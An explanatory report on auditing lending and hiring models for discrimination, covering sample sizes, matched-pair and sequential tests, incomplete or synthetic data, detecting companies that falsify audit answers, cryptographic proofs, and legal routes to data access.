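The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To detect a difference between rates of 50% and 45%, the auditor needs about 1,560 records per group, or 3,120 in all.

Smaller gaps take many more records to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the Cambridge research unit MRC CBU, gives 389 records per group for telling 50% from 40%, about a quarter as many as for telling 50% from 45%. It gives 25 per group for telling 70% from 30%, the rates at the lender with two neighbourhoods.

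The impact ratio is a poor guide to how much data an auditor needs. Rates of 50% and 40% have a ratio of 0.8, and so do rates of 10% and 8%, but detecting the second difference takes far more data, about 3,200 records per group. An employer that hires one applicant in ten may never get that many applications for one job. Unequal group sizes also raise the total number of records needed. If only 10% of the lender's applicants belong to group B, the auditor needs about 8,700 records to detect the five-point gap, because extra records from group A don't make the estimate of group B's rate more precise.

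### What matched pairs save

Suppose instead that the auditor can query the model, and that swapping race reverses 5% of its decisions, always to group B's disadvantage. The two versions of the applications then have approval rates five points apart, the same gap as before. With 120 matched pairs, the auditor should expect six reversals. If the model favoured neither group, each reversal would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* describes this method, an exact test, for small numbers of disagreeing pairs. The chance of all six reversals going the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%, which is significant at the 5% level. Five reversals would not be enough, because the chance of all five going the same way is 6.3%.

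With 120 pairs, the auditor should expect six reversals but has only a 56% chance of seeing six or more. To reach 80% power, the auditor needs about 157 pairs, or 314 queries, which is still only a tenth of the 3,120 records. The choice of test also matters a little. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the exact test has considerably less power than the mid-p variant, under which five reversals in one direction would be enough.

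Pairing saves so much because two random samples contain different people. One sample may happen to include more applicants with high incomes, and the auditor needs many records before such accidents average out. In a matched pair, both versions have the same income, debts and address, so only the reversals add noise. If r is the share of pairs that reverse and g is the net gap, the variances are

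separate samples: a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) = 0.4975

matched pairs: r − g² = 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.0475

The number of cases needed is proportional to the variance, which explains the tenfold saving. The saving shrinks when reversals go in both directions. In Gao and colleagues' hiring experiment, changing the name altered Llama-3.1-8B's answer in 15% of pairs, but the net gap was only three percentage points. An auditor would need about 1,300 pairs to detect that gap reliably.

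Even if none of 120 pairs reverse, the true share of reversals could be as high as 2.5%.

The 120 pairs test whether the model responds to race itself, while the 1,560 records per group test whether the groups get different results for any reason, so an auditor can't save money by using the pairs instead of the records. At the lender with two neighbourhoods, swapping race a million times would reverse no decisions, but 25 records per group would probably reveal the gap between the groups.

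### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An auditor who pays for each query will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But if they repeat an ordinary 5% significance test after every few queries and stop at the first significant result, they will accuse fair models far more than 5% of the time, because each repeat is another chance of a false alarm.

Sequential tests have stopping rules designed for repeated checks. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, propose one for a regulator that tolerates a small gap, such as five percentage points. After each query, the auditor finds the pair of approval rates that best fits the answers with a gap above five points, and the pair that fits best with a gap of five points or less. The auditor then compares the two:

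evidence = log(likelihood of the answers with a gap above 5 points / likelihood with a gap of 5 points or less)

The auditor reports a violation if the evidence reaches 2.77, meaning the answers are 16 times as likely under a violation as under compliance. The auditor passes the model if the evidence falls to −1.56, where the answers are almost five times as likely under compliance. Otherwise the auditor keeps querying, up to a limit of 4,000 queries.

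Suppose the model approves 60 of the first 100 people from group A and 40 of the first 100 from group B. The best-fitting approval rates are 60% and 40% if the gap between groups exceeds the tolerance, and 52.5% and 47.5% if it stays within it. The first pair makes the model's answers about ten times as likely as the second does, so the evidence is 2.28. That is not enough to report a violation, and the auditor keeps querying. If the same rates hold until there are 125 people in each group, the evidence reaches 2.84 and the auditor reports a violation.

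Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried this on two neural networks that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and tested the gap between men and women. One network used Californian census survey data and the other used the Adult data. They compared three kinds of output: yes-or-no decisions, scores between 0 and 1, and logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into scores.

| Data | True gap | Mean queries with decisions | With scores | With logits |
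|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

California is harder because its gap is only about four points above the tolerance, compared with twelve for Adult. Individual runs also varied widely around the averages. With decisions only, five of the 20 California runs used all 4,000 queries without reaching an answer, so the other 15 must have stopped after about 1,800 on average. None of the 20 gave the wrong answer, but an ordinary test on all 4,000 decisions was right every time.

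The method worked less well for the gap in true positive rates, which is calculated only from people who actually earn more than $50,000. On the Adult data this gap was 7.5 points, and the auditor reached a conclusion in only four of 20 runs before running out of the 3,362 people available. A regulator that adopts sequential testing therefore needs to decide in advance what happens to a company whose audit is inconclusive.

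Pitsiorlas and colleagues borrowed their two limits from a classical test of one exact hypothesis against another, and do not claim that the limits guarantee particular error rates here. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) presents a method that guarantees a maximum rate of false alarms, no matter when the auditor stops. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and repeatedly bets on the difference between the model's answers for one person from each group. If the model treats the groups equally on average, no betting strategy has an expected profit, and the chance of ever turning $1 into more than $20 is at most 5%. An auditor who passes $20 can therefore report a disparity. For example, someone who always stakes a fifth of their money on group A doing better would pass $20 after 17 wins without a loss. Rounds in which both people get the same answer leave the money unchanged. The method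 also works when the auditor allows some difference between the groups, and when the model's approval rates change over time.

### Whether scores really save queries

The tests with scores and logits measure a substitute for the decision, so the saving from logits in California is a weaker argument than it seems for giving auditors more than decisions. These tests compare the groups' average scores or logits, which can differ when approval rates don't. Suppose a lender's threshold is 620. If everyone in group A scores 700 and everyone in group B scores 640, the lender approves them all despite the 60-point difference. If everyone in group A scores 625 and everyone in group B scores 615, the difference is only ten points, but the lender approves all of group A and nobody from group B.

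A five-point tolerance for approval rates has no exact equivalent in logits, so Pitsiorlas and colleagues had to set a separate one. A stricter tolerance would produce quicker findings of violation, so some of the saving may come from that choice. When they tested true positive rates on the California data, logits did worse than decisions. Both models complied, and the decision audits usually passed them, while the logit audits were mostly inconclusive.

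Goyal and colleagues kept the target the same at every level of access and found that seeing more than the decisions helped little, even with only four or ten queries. To measure a selection-rate gap, an auditor with a limited budget should probably ask for more queries before asking for logits.

### Choosing the most informative queries

The auditors in these tests picked people at random. They could instead choose each query for what it would add. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a method called BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditing) to do this for language models that score text:

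1. Query the model on a small starting sample.
2. Train two small stand-in models that both roughly reproduce every score seen so far. Make the gap between groups as large as possible in one and as small as possible in the other.
3. Treat the two gaps as the limits of the range in which the true gap probably lies.
4. Query the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most, then retrain them.
5. Stop when the range is narrow enough, and report its midpoint.

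Hartmann and colleagues audited two models for gaps in AUC between groups. For a hate speech detector, AUC measures how well the model ranks hateful comments about each group above harmless ones. The detector, which they had deliberately biased, had a gap of about 0.14. The other model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, guessed people's occupations from their biographies, with gaps between men and women of about 0.02 to 0.045. They counted how many queries each method needed to bring its average error over 20 runs below a target.

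| Audit | Target error | Random sample balanced by group | Stand-ins, without choosing queries | BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Hate speech | 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

At the strict target, BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries for hate speech and five times fewer for biographies. The stand-in models produced most of that saving, and choosing the queries cut the remaining number by a third to two-thirds. At the loose target for biographies, BAFA saved little, and one of the simpler variants needed only 100 queries.

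An error of 0.02 is also nearly as large as some of the gaps in the biographies, so an auditor who met the strict target might still be unsure whether a gap existed. Hartmann and colleagues knew the true gap, so they could tell when the error had fallen far enough. A real auditor would have to rely on the range from the stand-ins. For hate speech, that range contained the true gap more than 95% of the time, but it was less reliable for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs more from the stand-ins. The method reduces the number of queries but not the data collection, because it needs the correct answer and a group label for each text in a pool of about 50,000. The repeated training also takes a lot of computing power.

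In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) analyse how many queries different auditing strategies need in theory. If an auditor estimates each group's approval rate from random queries, the number needed per group grows with 1/error², however complex the model is. If the auditor instead rebuilds the model and measures the copy, the number also grows with the model's complexity, and the company may object to the copying.

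In a third proposed strategy, the auditor submits one person from each group, and the company returns only the difference between the two answers. The average difference equals the selection-rate gap however the auditor pairs people up, and the auditor can choose the pairs likely to reveal most about where the groups diverge. Because each pair consists of two different people, this pairing doesn't automatically reduce the number of queries needed, as changing only a person's race does.

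### Small or incomplete logs

An auditor working from logs can't order more cases, and the company may hand over only some of its records. Zaccour and colleagues simulated the consequences with data on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 people, mostly on low incomes, in New York State. They trained models on 70% of each dataset to predict reoffending or public health insurance coverage, and kept the rest for the auditor. The auditor received group totals, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without outputs. In the last case, the auditor knew the type of model and its settings and had to train a replica.

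The parole model was seven percentage points more likely to predict reoffending for Black people than for white people. In more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records, and in 25% of samples of 500, the difference was reversed, so an auditor could have concluded that the model disadvantaged white people. By the formula at the start of this section, telling 70% from 63% takes about 710 records per group, which suggests why a sample of 1,000 is too small.

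Even so, these error rates look high for an auditor of one fixed model. With groups of these sizes and about 70% of people predicted to reoffend, sampling error alone would reverse the sign in about 1% of samples of 1,000. The simulations also varied the split between training and audit data and resampled the records, which probably added to the spread. Zaccour and colleagues' advice to get at least several hundred good records per group is still sound. An audit of Black women or older Hispanic men needs that many from each of those smaller groups.

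Auditors who trained a replica got equally reliable results from the same number of test records, but had to use 70% of their data for training. For the parole model, they would have needed about 2.6 times as many records to come close to the accuracy of the full audit.

Missing inputs matter if the auditor has to run the records through the model again. If the log already contains the original decisions, deleting the income column does not change the approval rates. When Zaccour and colleagues reran records, the results became unreliable once they had removed two or three of the least important inputs from the insurance data, or five to seven from the parole data. Losing just one important input could mislead the auditor, and where the true disparity was large, missing inputs pulled the estimate towards zero.

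Errors also arose when Zaccour and colleagues deleted values of the five most important inputs for the disadvantaged group alone. With 1% missing, only 72% of estimates stayed within the range that complete data gave, and only 25% did when the auditor used a replica. The errors made large disparities look slightly smaller and created apparent disparities where there had been almost none.

*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a plain-language summary by the same researchers, concludes that incomplete data usually hide disparities, so people should take a disparity seriously even when it comes from imperfect data. That is reasonable for a large disparity but less convincing for a small one, which a short log or uneven gaps in the records could have produced.

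### Adding noise to group totals

Companies often cite privacy as a reason to withhold records. One answer is differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures to make it hard to tell whether a particular person is in the data. Lowering a setting called epsilon increases both the noise and the privacy. In the version that Zaccour and colleagues tested, the typical error in each count is 1/epsilon people, or two people when epsilon is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.05.

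An error of 20 people hardly matters in a large log. With 5,000 records split evenly between two groups, it changes a group's approval rate by less than one percentage point. With 1,000 records, it changes the rate by four points, enough to hide or create a modest gap. This matches the simulations, in which auditors with more than about 5,000 records could draw reliable conclusions even with epsilon at 0.05, while those with 1,000 records needed an epsilon of about 0.5.

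Noisy totals are therefore a good way to publish approval rates for large groups. But the auditor can't regroup them afterwards, so totals for a whole hiring vendor would hide disparities at particular positions.

### Synthetic records

Synthetic data are meant to offer the flexibility of individual records without exposing anyone. A program learns the patterns in real records and generates artificial records that follow them. Zaccour and colleagues tried four such programs, and all four understated disparities. With one, PrivBayes, the groups always appeared to receive equal treatment, even when the researchers had made the real disparity very large. Estimates from the other three rarely fell within the range given by the real data.

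Yuan and Wang (2025) are more optimistic. In *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, they propose that auditors generate synthetic records and then delete the real ones. They compared six fairness measures on real and synthetic versions of the Adult, COMPAS and diabetes data, and concluded that synthetic data approximate the real data well because the average difference was always below 0.1.

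The paper's own results undermine this conclusion. For one model on the Adult data, the selection-rate gap between men and women was 0.193 in the real records and 0.011 in the synthetic ones, so an auditor using the synthetic records would have missed nearly all of it. Across all six measures, the real and synthetic values for that model differed by an average of 0.078, but many of the real values were small. An auditor who ignored the data and reported zero for every measure would have had an average error of 0.092, which also meets the standard.

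The loss is not inevitable. To save computing time, Yuan and Wang preserved only the strongest relationships between pairs of columns, which can erase a link between sex and income. They report that results improved when they set the program to preserve the link between the protected attribute and the outcome. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) found that fairness measures on its synthetic test data closely matched those on real data. It addresses a different problem, where the auditor has no complete dataset and uses outside data to supply the missing demographic information.

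An auditor who is offered synthetic records can test them by asking for the real approval totals by group, with a little noise added if necessary, and comparing the two. If the synthetic records do not reproduce the gap between groups in the real totals, the auditor should not use them to look for the cause of that gap.

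## Can the auditor trust the answers and the records?

Checking synthetic records against real approval totals works only if the totals are genuine. If a company recognises an audit, it can give different answers from those it gives customers, and a company that supplies records can choose which ones to include. Researchers call this fairwashing when a company does it to look fairer than it is. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites a precedent from outside lending and hiring, the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, which showed that software can behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

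If the answers meet the legal threshold and are consistent with one another, an auditor with no other evidence can't tell them from a fair model's answers, even by sending more queries to the same interface. Goyal and colleagues found that auditors who saw only decisions did no better than chance at detecting substituted answers. The auditor also needs evidence from a source the company doesn't control.

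### Comparing the audit interface with what customers see

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-source audit. The auditor sends most queries through an interface that the company provides for audits, then compares some of the answers with what ordinary users get.

For a lender, the second source could be decision letters. Suppose the audit interface of the lender with two neighbourhoods reports the true approval rate for group A, 70%, but a rate of 56% for group B, which makes the impact ratio exactly 0.8. The true rate for group B is 30%, so at least 26 of the 100 answers about group B are false. The auditor collects letters from a random selection of group B applicants and submits the same applications through the interface:

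chance of at least one contradiction = 1 − (1 − share of false answers)^(letters checked)

| Share of answers that are false | Letters needed for a 95% chance of a contradiction |
|---|---|
| 26% | 10 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A single contradiction rarely proves dishonesty, because honest companies produce some too. A loan officer may have overruled the model, or the lender may have updated it since sending the letter. The two sources may also describe people differently. A recruitment firm's audit interface might have a field for sex, while its public application form has only names. The auditor needs a rule for matching the two sources and an estimate of how often the rule is wrong. Guessing sex from the last letter of French first names was right 94.2% of the time in one test. At that error rate, an honest company would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons,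 and would produce 13 or more less than one time in twenty.

The central result is that a two-source audit is useful when this matching rule is imperfect but informative, because the interface then saves the auditor from collecting thousands of letters. If the auditor can work out from what users see exactly what the interface should return, they can check every answer, but they could also have done the whole audit with the user data. If they can't work it out at all, they depend on the interface and can't check it.

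Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated an audit of a model that predicted income and had an impact ratio of 0.24 between women and men. To appear to comply, the company had to change about 32% of its unfavourable answers about women to favourable ones. The auditor matched the two sources with the rule for French names. It detected the manipulation 70% of the time when it used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons, and every time when it used about 340. Queries used for comparisons can't be used to measure the gap, so detecting manipulation more reliably makes the estimate of the gap less precise.

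These figures hold only if the auditor estimates the matching rule's error rate from outside sources, such as a census, and the company cannot recognise the auditor among its ordinary users. A company that supplied the error rate itself could make any number of mismatches look normal.

During the 2024 European elections, researchers found that data from TikTok's official interface differed from what its public site showed. Researchers have also found inconsistencies in data that Meta supplied to them. A discrepancy gives the auditor a reason to stop relying on the interface until the company explains it, although it does not show intent, since a faulty data feed would look the same.

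### Judging whether the answers are plausible

An auditor who can't see what customers get may still know what sensible answers look like. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) give the auditor a private set of cases with known correct answers. The auditor submits the cases, measures the selection-rate gap, and counts the wrong answers. If the error rate is higher than that of good models for the same task, the auditor suspects manipulation.

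Suppose the auditor knows that 70 of the lender's 100 group A applicants would repay, and 30 of the 100 in group B. Any answers that approve both groups at the same rate must be wrong about at least 40 of the 200 applicants, or 20%. If good models are wrong about 10% of applicants, the auditor should doubt these answers. If good models are wrong about 25%, a 20% error rate wouldn't stand out. If equal numbers in each group would repay, answers with equal approval rates can be right about every applicant, so checking the error rate can't expose false answers. Yet this is the case where a real gap in approval rates would be hardest to justify.

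The formal guarantee lets the auditor calculate the chance of detection before starting, from the number of cases, the error rate they will tolerate, and how far the correct answers are from equal rates. The chance is zero if the correct answers show no gap, and reaches certainty when the distance from equal rates is as large as the tolerated error. The calculation assumes that every plausible model is equally likely, which nobody can check. It also assumes that an honest company's model is always accurate enough to pass, but an honest lender with an inaccurate model would fail.

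The cases must also stay private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company can always find answers that look both fair and honest if it knows how the auditor judges plausibility. This rules out public test datasets as a safeguard.

In tests on census data and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points before the check exposed it. When the researchers increased the number of cases from 100 to as many as 5,000, the gap that a company could hide fell to zero in only one of four tests, which involved predicting whether the person in a photograph was smiling. Different models' predictions about smiles rarely differ, so the auditor could set a strict limit on errors. However, the tests favoured the company, which knew that the queries came from an auditor and saw them all before answering any.

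Credit decisions are more like the three tests where some manipulation stayed hidden, because repayment is hard to predict. The auditor also faces the problem of selective labels, rarely knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid.

### Changes after the audit

Genuine answers describe the model on the day of the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company could change afterwards without contradicting any answer it gave. Even if the auditor chooses the best possible people to check,

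possible increase in the gap ≥ (people whose decisions could change to widen the gap − people checked) / size of the larger group

At the lender, the gap between the groups would widen if the 30 refused members of group A or the 30 approved members of group B received the opposite decision. If the auditor has checked 20 of these 60 people, opposite decisions for the other 40 could widen the gap by 40 points, from 40 to 80. Checking more of them reduces the possible increase, but only checking all 60 rules it out.

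This is a worst case, because it assumes the company can fit any pattern of individual decisions. A simple credit model can't do that, since changing how it treats one applicant also changes how it treats similar ones. In experiments with a simple model on the COMPAS data, Verma and colleagues found that the model had very little room to change once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. The bound matters more for flexible models such as large neural networks. For those, the auditor needs to repeat the audit or have some assurance that the model hasn't changed.

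### Auditors who pool their results

Repeated audits need many realistic queries, and one hospital or employer may have only a few hundred. Several organisations could each query the same model and share their counts of favourable decisions while keeping the underlying records private. They should add up the counts instead of averaging their separate estimates, which can vary widely when the organisations hold different data. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 auditors of a language model that flagged toxic comments. The model's true gap between comments mentioning Christians and those mentioning Muslims was 23 points. When the auditors held very different comments, the middle 90% of their separate estimates spanned 181 points.

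Pooling also means trusting the other auditors, and Biswas and colleagues found that a single dishonest one could sometimes make an unfair model appear fair. Their defence compares each auditor's new counts with that auditor's own earlier ones:

weight of a new report = 1 / (1 + S)²

S is the number of standard deviations between the new report and what the auditor's history predicts, capped at eight. A report three standard deviations away gets a weight of 1/16. Comparing auditors with their own past protects an honest organisation with unusual data, which a method that discards outliers would exclude.

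In a test with models that guessed occupations from short biographies, 20 honest auditors worked alongside between one and 19 dishonest ones. Without a defence, the group wrongly declared an unfair model fair in 97% of runs. The defence cut this to 3%, while taking the median rate gave 24%. Models that were only slightly unfair remained the hardest to judge, with wrong verdicts in 9% of runs. The defence looks for auditors who keep adjusting their reports, as the dishonest ones did in these tests, so it may work less well against false reports that stay consistent. The method also assumes that the company answers auditors as it answers everyone else, so it can't replace a two-source audit.

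### Is the log complete?

An auditor working from logs has to worry about missing records. Unlike a false answer, which contradicts somebody's decision letter, a missing record doesn't conflict with anything else in the log. If the lender's file omits 40 of the 70 group B applicants it refused, group B's approval rate appears to be 50% instead of 30%, even though every remaining row is accurate.

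The auditor should therefore ask for every application in a fixed period, preferably where the law requires the company to keep or file them. A random sample is no substitute if the company decides what the auditor samples from. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, suggest a safer order for US banks, which already have to file records of mortgage applications:

1. When the bank files its records, it publishes a cryptographic commitment to them. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the records but no longer matches if anyone changes them.
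2. The examiner then issues a random number, which the bank could not have predicted.
3. That number determines which records the examiner checks.

Next, the auditor can check the log against records that the company doesn't control. Applicants have confirmation emails and refusal letters, and credit bureaus record a lender's requests for credit reports. If a tenth of refusals are missing from the log, an auditor who checks 29 randomly chosen refused applicants has a 95% chance of finding at least one who isn't there, by the same formula as for decision letters. The auditor has to find these people without the company's help, and people who come forward to complain aren't a random selection. The auditor can also compare totals. If a bureau recorded 12,000 requests from a lender whose log contains 9,000 applications, the lender has to explain the difference, though some of those requests may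 concern existing customers.

Replaying the logged inputs through the live model tests whether it produced the logged decisions. This works best if the model always gives the same score for the same input, as pymetrics' models did. The company also has to keep old versions, since a legitimate update would change some answers. Replay can't find missing records, and if the company controls both the log and the interface, agreement between them shows only that they are consistent. Also comparing them with the letters a few applicants received makes the test much stronger.

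### Proving which model made the decision

Cryptography can show that a decision about a customer came from the model that was audited. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, and the auditor tests that model. The company can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to a decision, which shows, without revealing the model, that the committed model produced the decision. A customer or regulator can check the proof without trusting the company.

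Proofs for simple models now take little time to produce and check. Uddin and colleagues used 32,768 real mortgage applications from 2022 and a model with four inputs, including income and loan amount. They split the records into 32 batches because a design that added up all the rows in one proof produced errors of 98% with only 8,192 rows. Each batch took less than four seconds to prove, or about two minutes in total, and checking all 32 proofs took less than two seconds. The proven selection-rate gap between white and non-white applicants was 6.2 points, compared with 6.5 in the full set of 102,477 applications. After the researchers retrained the model, a proof made with one version correctly failed the check for the other.

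A different kind of proof can handle larger models. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) proved a fairness measure for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. They saved time by calculating the measure from the parameters and summary information about the inputs, so the proof doesn't count decisions about particular applicants. The software Uddin and colleagues used can't yet handle gradient-boosted trees, a common type of model for tabular data, without custom work.

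Other methods take less computation. A company could commit to all its decisions and then prove only a random sample of them, which gives a statistical assurance instead of a complete one. If a different model made 1% of the decisions, about 300 proofs would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The company could also run the model inside secure hardware that certifies which program it ran. This is almost as fast as running the model normally, but the auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have broken such hardware.

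A valid proof does not show that the data were accurate or representative. Uddin and colleagues discovered this when an impossible loan-to-value ratio, probably a placeholder code, stalled one batch. After they capped extreme values throughout the data, the gap in the full set fell from 9.1 to 6.5 points. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, add that a proof about the audit data may not hold for other applicants. This weakness at least partly affected six of the nine published schemes they reviewed. They recommend using fresh data that the company has not seen.

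### Which evidence is easier to verify

An auditor can check a single answer about as easily as a single record, by comparing it with an applicant's letter. Completeness is easier to check when probing, because the auditor wrote the queries and knows whether each one got an answer. Showing that a log is complete requires outside evidence.

A company creates most of its records before it knows that anyone will audit them, but when it answers an audit query it may already know who is asking. By the time it learns of an audit, applicants, credit bureaus and sometimes regulators have their own records of the same events. For lenders and employers, a full log that the company had to file by a fixed date is therefore easier to trust than answers from an interface built for auditors. A log whose entries the company chose is harder to trust than either. Auditors could remove much of the advantage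 of logs by probing through the channel that customers use, but a fictitious borrower needs an identity and a credit history, which are much harder to invent than a résumé.

The detection rates for all these methods come from simulations in which researchers played both company and auditor, and so knew which answers were false. None of the studies tried its method on a working lender or employer, where model updates, staff decisions and data errors would cause mismatches even if nobody cheated, at a rate that has not been measured. The mortgage proofs used real applications, but the researchers trained the model themselves and used a fixed string in place of the examiner's random number. They have not yet built the step that commits a bank to its full records before sampling, which would stop it from leaving some out.

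## Which kind of access an auditor can obtain

A company will answer audit queries or commit to its records only if it agrees to or someone can make it. As Zaccour and colleagues point out, the organisation under audit mostly sets the terms on which auditors get data, regardless of what the audit needs. Auditors therefore often have to pick a method that fits the access they can get, which differs a great deal between a hiring website and a public agency or bank.

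### Testing a public website without permission

An auditor who has no agreement with a company can still use its website as a customer would. They can run a probing audit by opening test accounts with invented details. They can also scrape the site, using a program to collect its pages, or ask volunteers to share what the site shows them. Scraped pages and volunteers' results are more like logs. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, warn that volunteers differ in ways nobody measures, so an auditor can rarely say which characteristic caused a result. Test accounts avoid that problem but take more work, because a site may demand a phone number for each account and block any that behave like a program.

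Probing with invented applicants works better for job sites than for banks. Anyone can upload an invented résumé, but lying on a loan application to a federally insured US bank is a crime, so people who test lenders usually only ask about loan terms. They learn how staff treat enquiries but little about how the model scores a full application.

For years the main legal worry in the United States was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation. Many websites' terms of service ban false details and scraping, and it was unclear whether breaking those terms counted as unauthorised access. Consumer Reports, in *New Paper: Opening Black Boxes*, reports that the law deterred researchers from trying. Christian Sandvig, who had proposed using sock puppets, and several other researchers challenged the law in 2016. Two of them,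 Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, wanted to post fictitious jobs and job seekers on hiring sites to see whether the rankings discriminated. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge held that breaking a public website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. The Act therefore did not prohibit their plan, so the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protected it.

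The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The next year the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. Companies can still sue for breach of contract. The data company hiQ Labs, which scraped public LinkedIn profiles, won early rulings under the Act, but in 2022 a judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Harpenau and colleagues note that some courts have sided with auditors who broke terms of service, but still considered the legal position uncertain in December 2025.

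The threat of a lawsuit can be enough to end an audit. In 2020 the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch recruited about 1,500 volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded what Instagram showed them. In 2021 Facebook, which owned Instagram, objected that the project broke its terms and collected posts by people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch ended the project and deleted the data because it did not want to risk a lawsuit with such a large company.

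Evidence from this kind of audit also has to convince a court. In *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, which considers French and EU law, Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) separate audits that check one exact rule from audits that explore how a system behaves, often by building a replica. A name swap checks an exact rule, because the auditor only has to show the judge two applications and two answers. But if the auditor took real people's résumés from the web, the court may refuse the evidence because those people did not consent. Exploratory audits can use invented inputs, but Le Merrer and colleagues expect a judge to give a replica little weight, and think such audits are mainly useful to whistleblowers. For both kinds, they advise first getting a right to audit from the law or the company, because auditors without one risk prosecution whatever they find.

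An auditor can avoid part of this problem by swapping names on invented résumés, as Gao and colleagues did. This method checks an exact rule without using anyone's data. US courts have also been fairly receptive to testers, at least in housing. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a Black tester who was falsely told that no flats were available could sue, even though she had never meant to rent one.

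### What public agencies disclose

Freedom of information laws cover public agencies but not most lenders and employers. The records an auditor gets from a request vary widely. Broward County gave ProPublica its COMPAS scores, but ProPublica did not get the formula, which Northpointe treated as a trade secret.

In the Dutch childcare allowance case, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only group totals, so it could show that the tax administration selected people with a foreign background for checks more often, but not which of the model's inputs were responsible. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, which has legal powers to inspect an organisation's systems, had already found in 2020 that the model used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality. It fined the tax administration €2.75 million the following year. Group totals can still help a claimant, because under EU equality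 law they can count as facts that suggest discrimination, and once a claimant has established such facts, the other side has to prove that there was none.

The French family allowance fund refused to give La Quadrature du Net its current fraud detection model, arguing that cheats could exploit it. The organisation eventually obtained the code for retired versions. By rebuilding a model from this code and running it on invented claimants, it could show which circumstances raised a person's score, such as having a low income. It could not be sure that the current model worked the same way. Without claimants' records, it also could not measure how often the fund had flagged people in each group.

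Rotterdam disclosed more than either. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the city's model for predicting welfare fraud and the data used to train it. The reporters could change one characteristic of an invented claimant to see how the score changed, and they could compare scores across realistic groups of people. But Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021, two years before they published. In both the French and Dutch cases, outsiders got the code only after the agency had stopped relying on it. Such late access helps establish what went wrong, but it is less useful to people being scored by a newer model.

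### Evidence from lawsuits

In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other through a process called discovery, as long as the demand is proportionate. Discovery can in principle give a claimant's expert everything, including logs, internal emails and the model. But the claimant first has to convince a judge that the complaint is plausible, usually without having seen any of this material.

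*Mobley v. Workday* shows how slow it can be to obtain access through litigation. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools and had been rejected every time. He had no logs and no query access. One of his better pieces of evidence was a rejection that arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had read the application. In July 2024 the judge let the main claims go ahead. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. That July, after more than two years of litigation, she ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on certain screening features.

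Legal discovery does not always reveal how a system works. In a 2017 case about the algorithm that scored Houston's teachers, the teachers' expert had limited access to the vendor's code but could not reproduce the scores. Courts commonly restrict who may see trade secrets, so other researchers cannot check the expert's work. If the parties settle, the public may never see the evidence.

A settlement, however, can give an auditor continuing access. In 2022 Meta settled a Justice Department case about housing advertisements by agreeing to change how it chose who saw them, so that the audience that saw each advertisement would be closer to the audience eligible to see it. An outside reviewer would check whether Meta met numerical targets, under court supervision due to run until June 2026. Meta did not have users' race on file, so the system used BISG to infer it.

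### Asking for one's own data

In the European Union, people can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. If it makes an automated decision with significant effects, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims the answer contains a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

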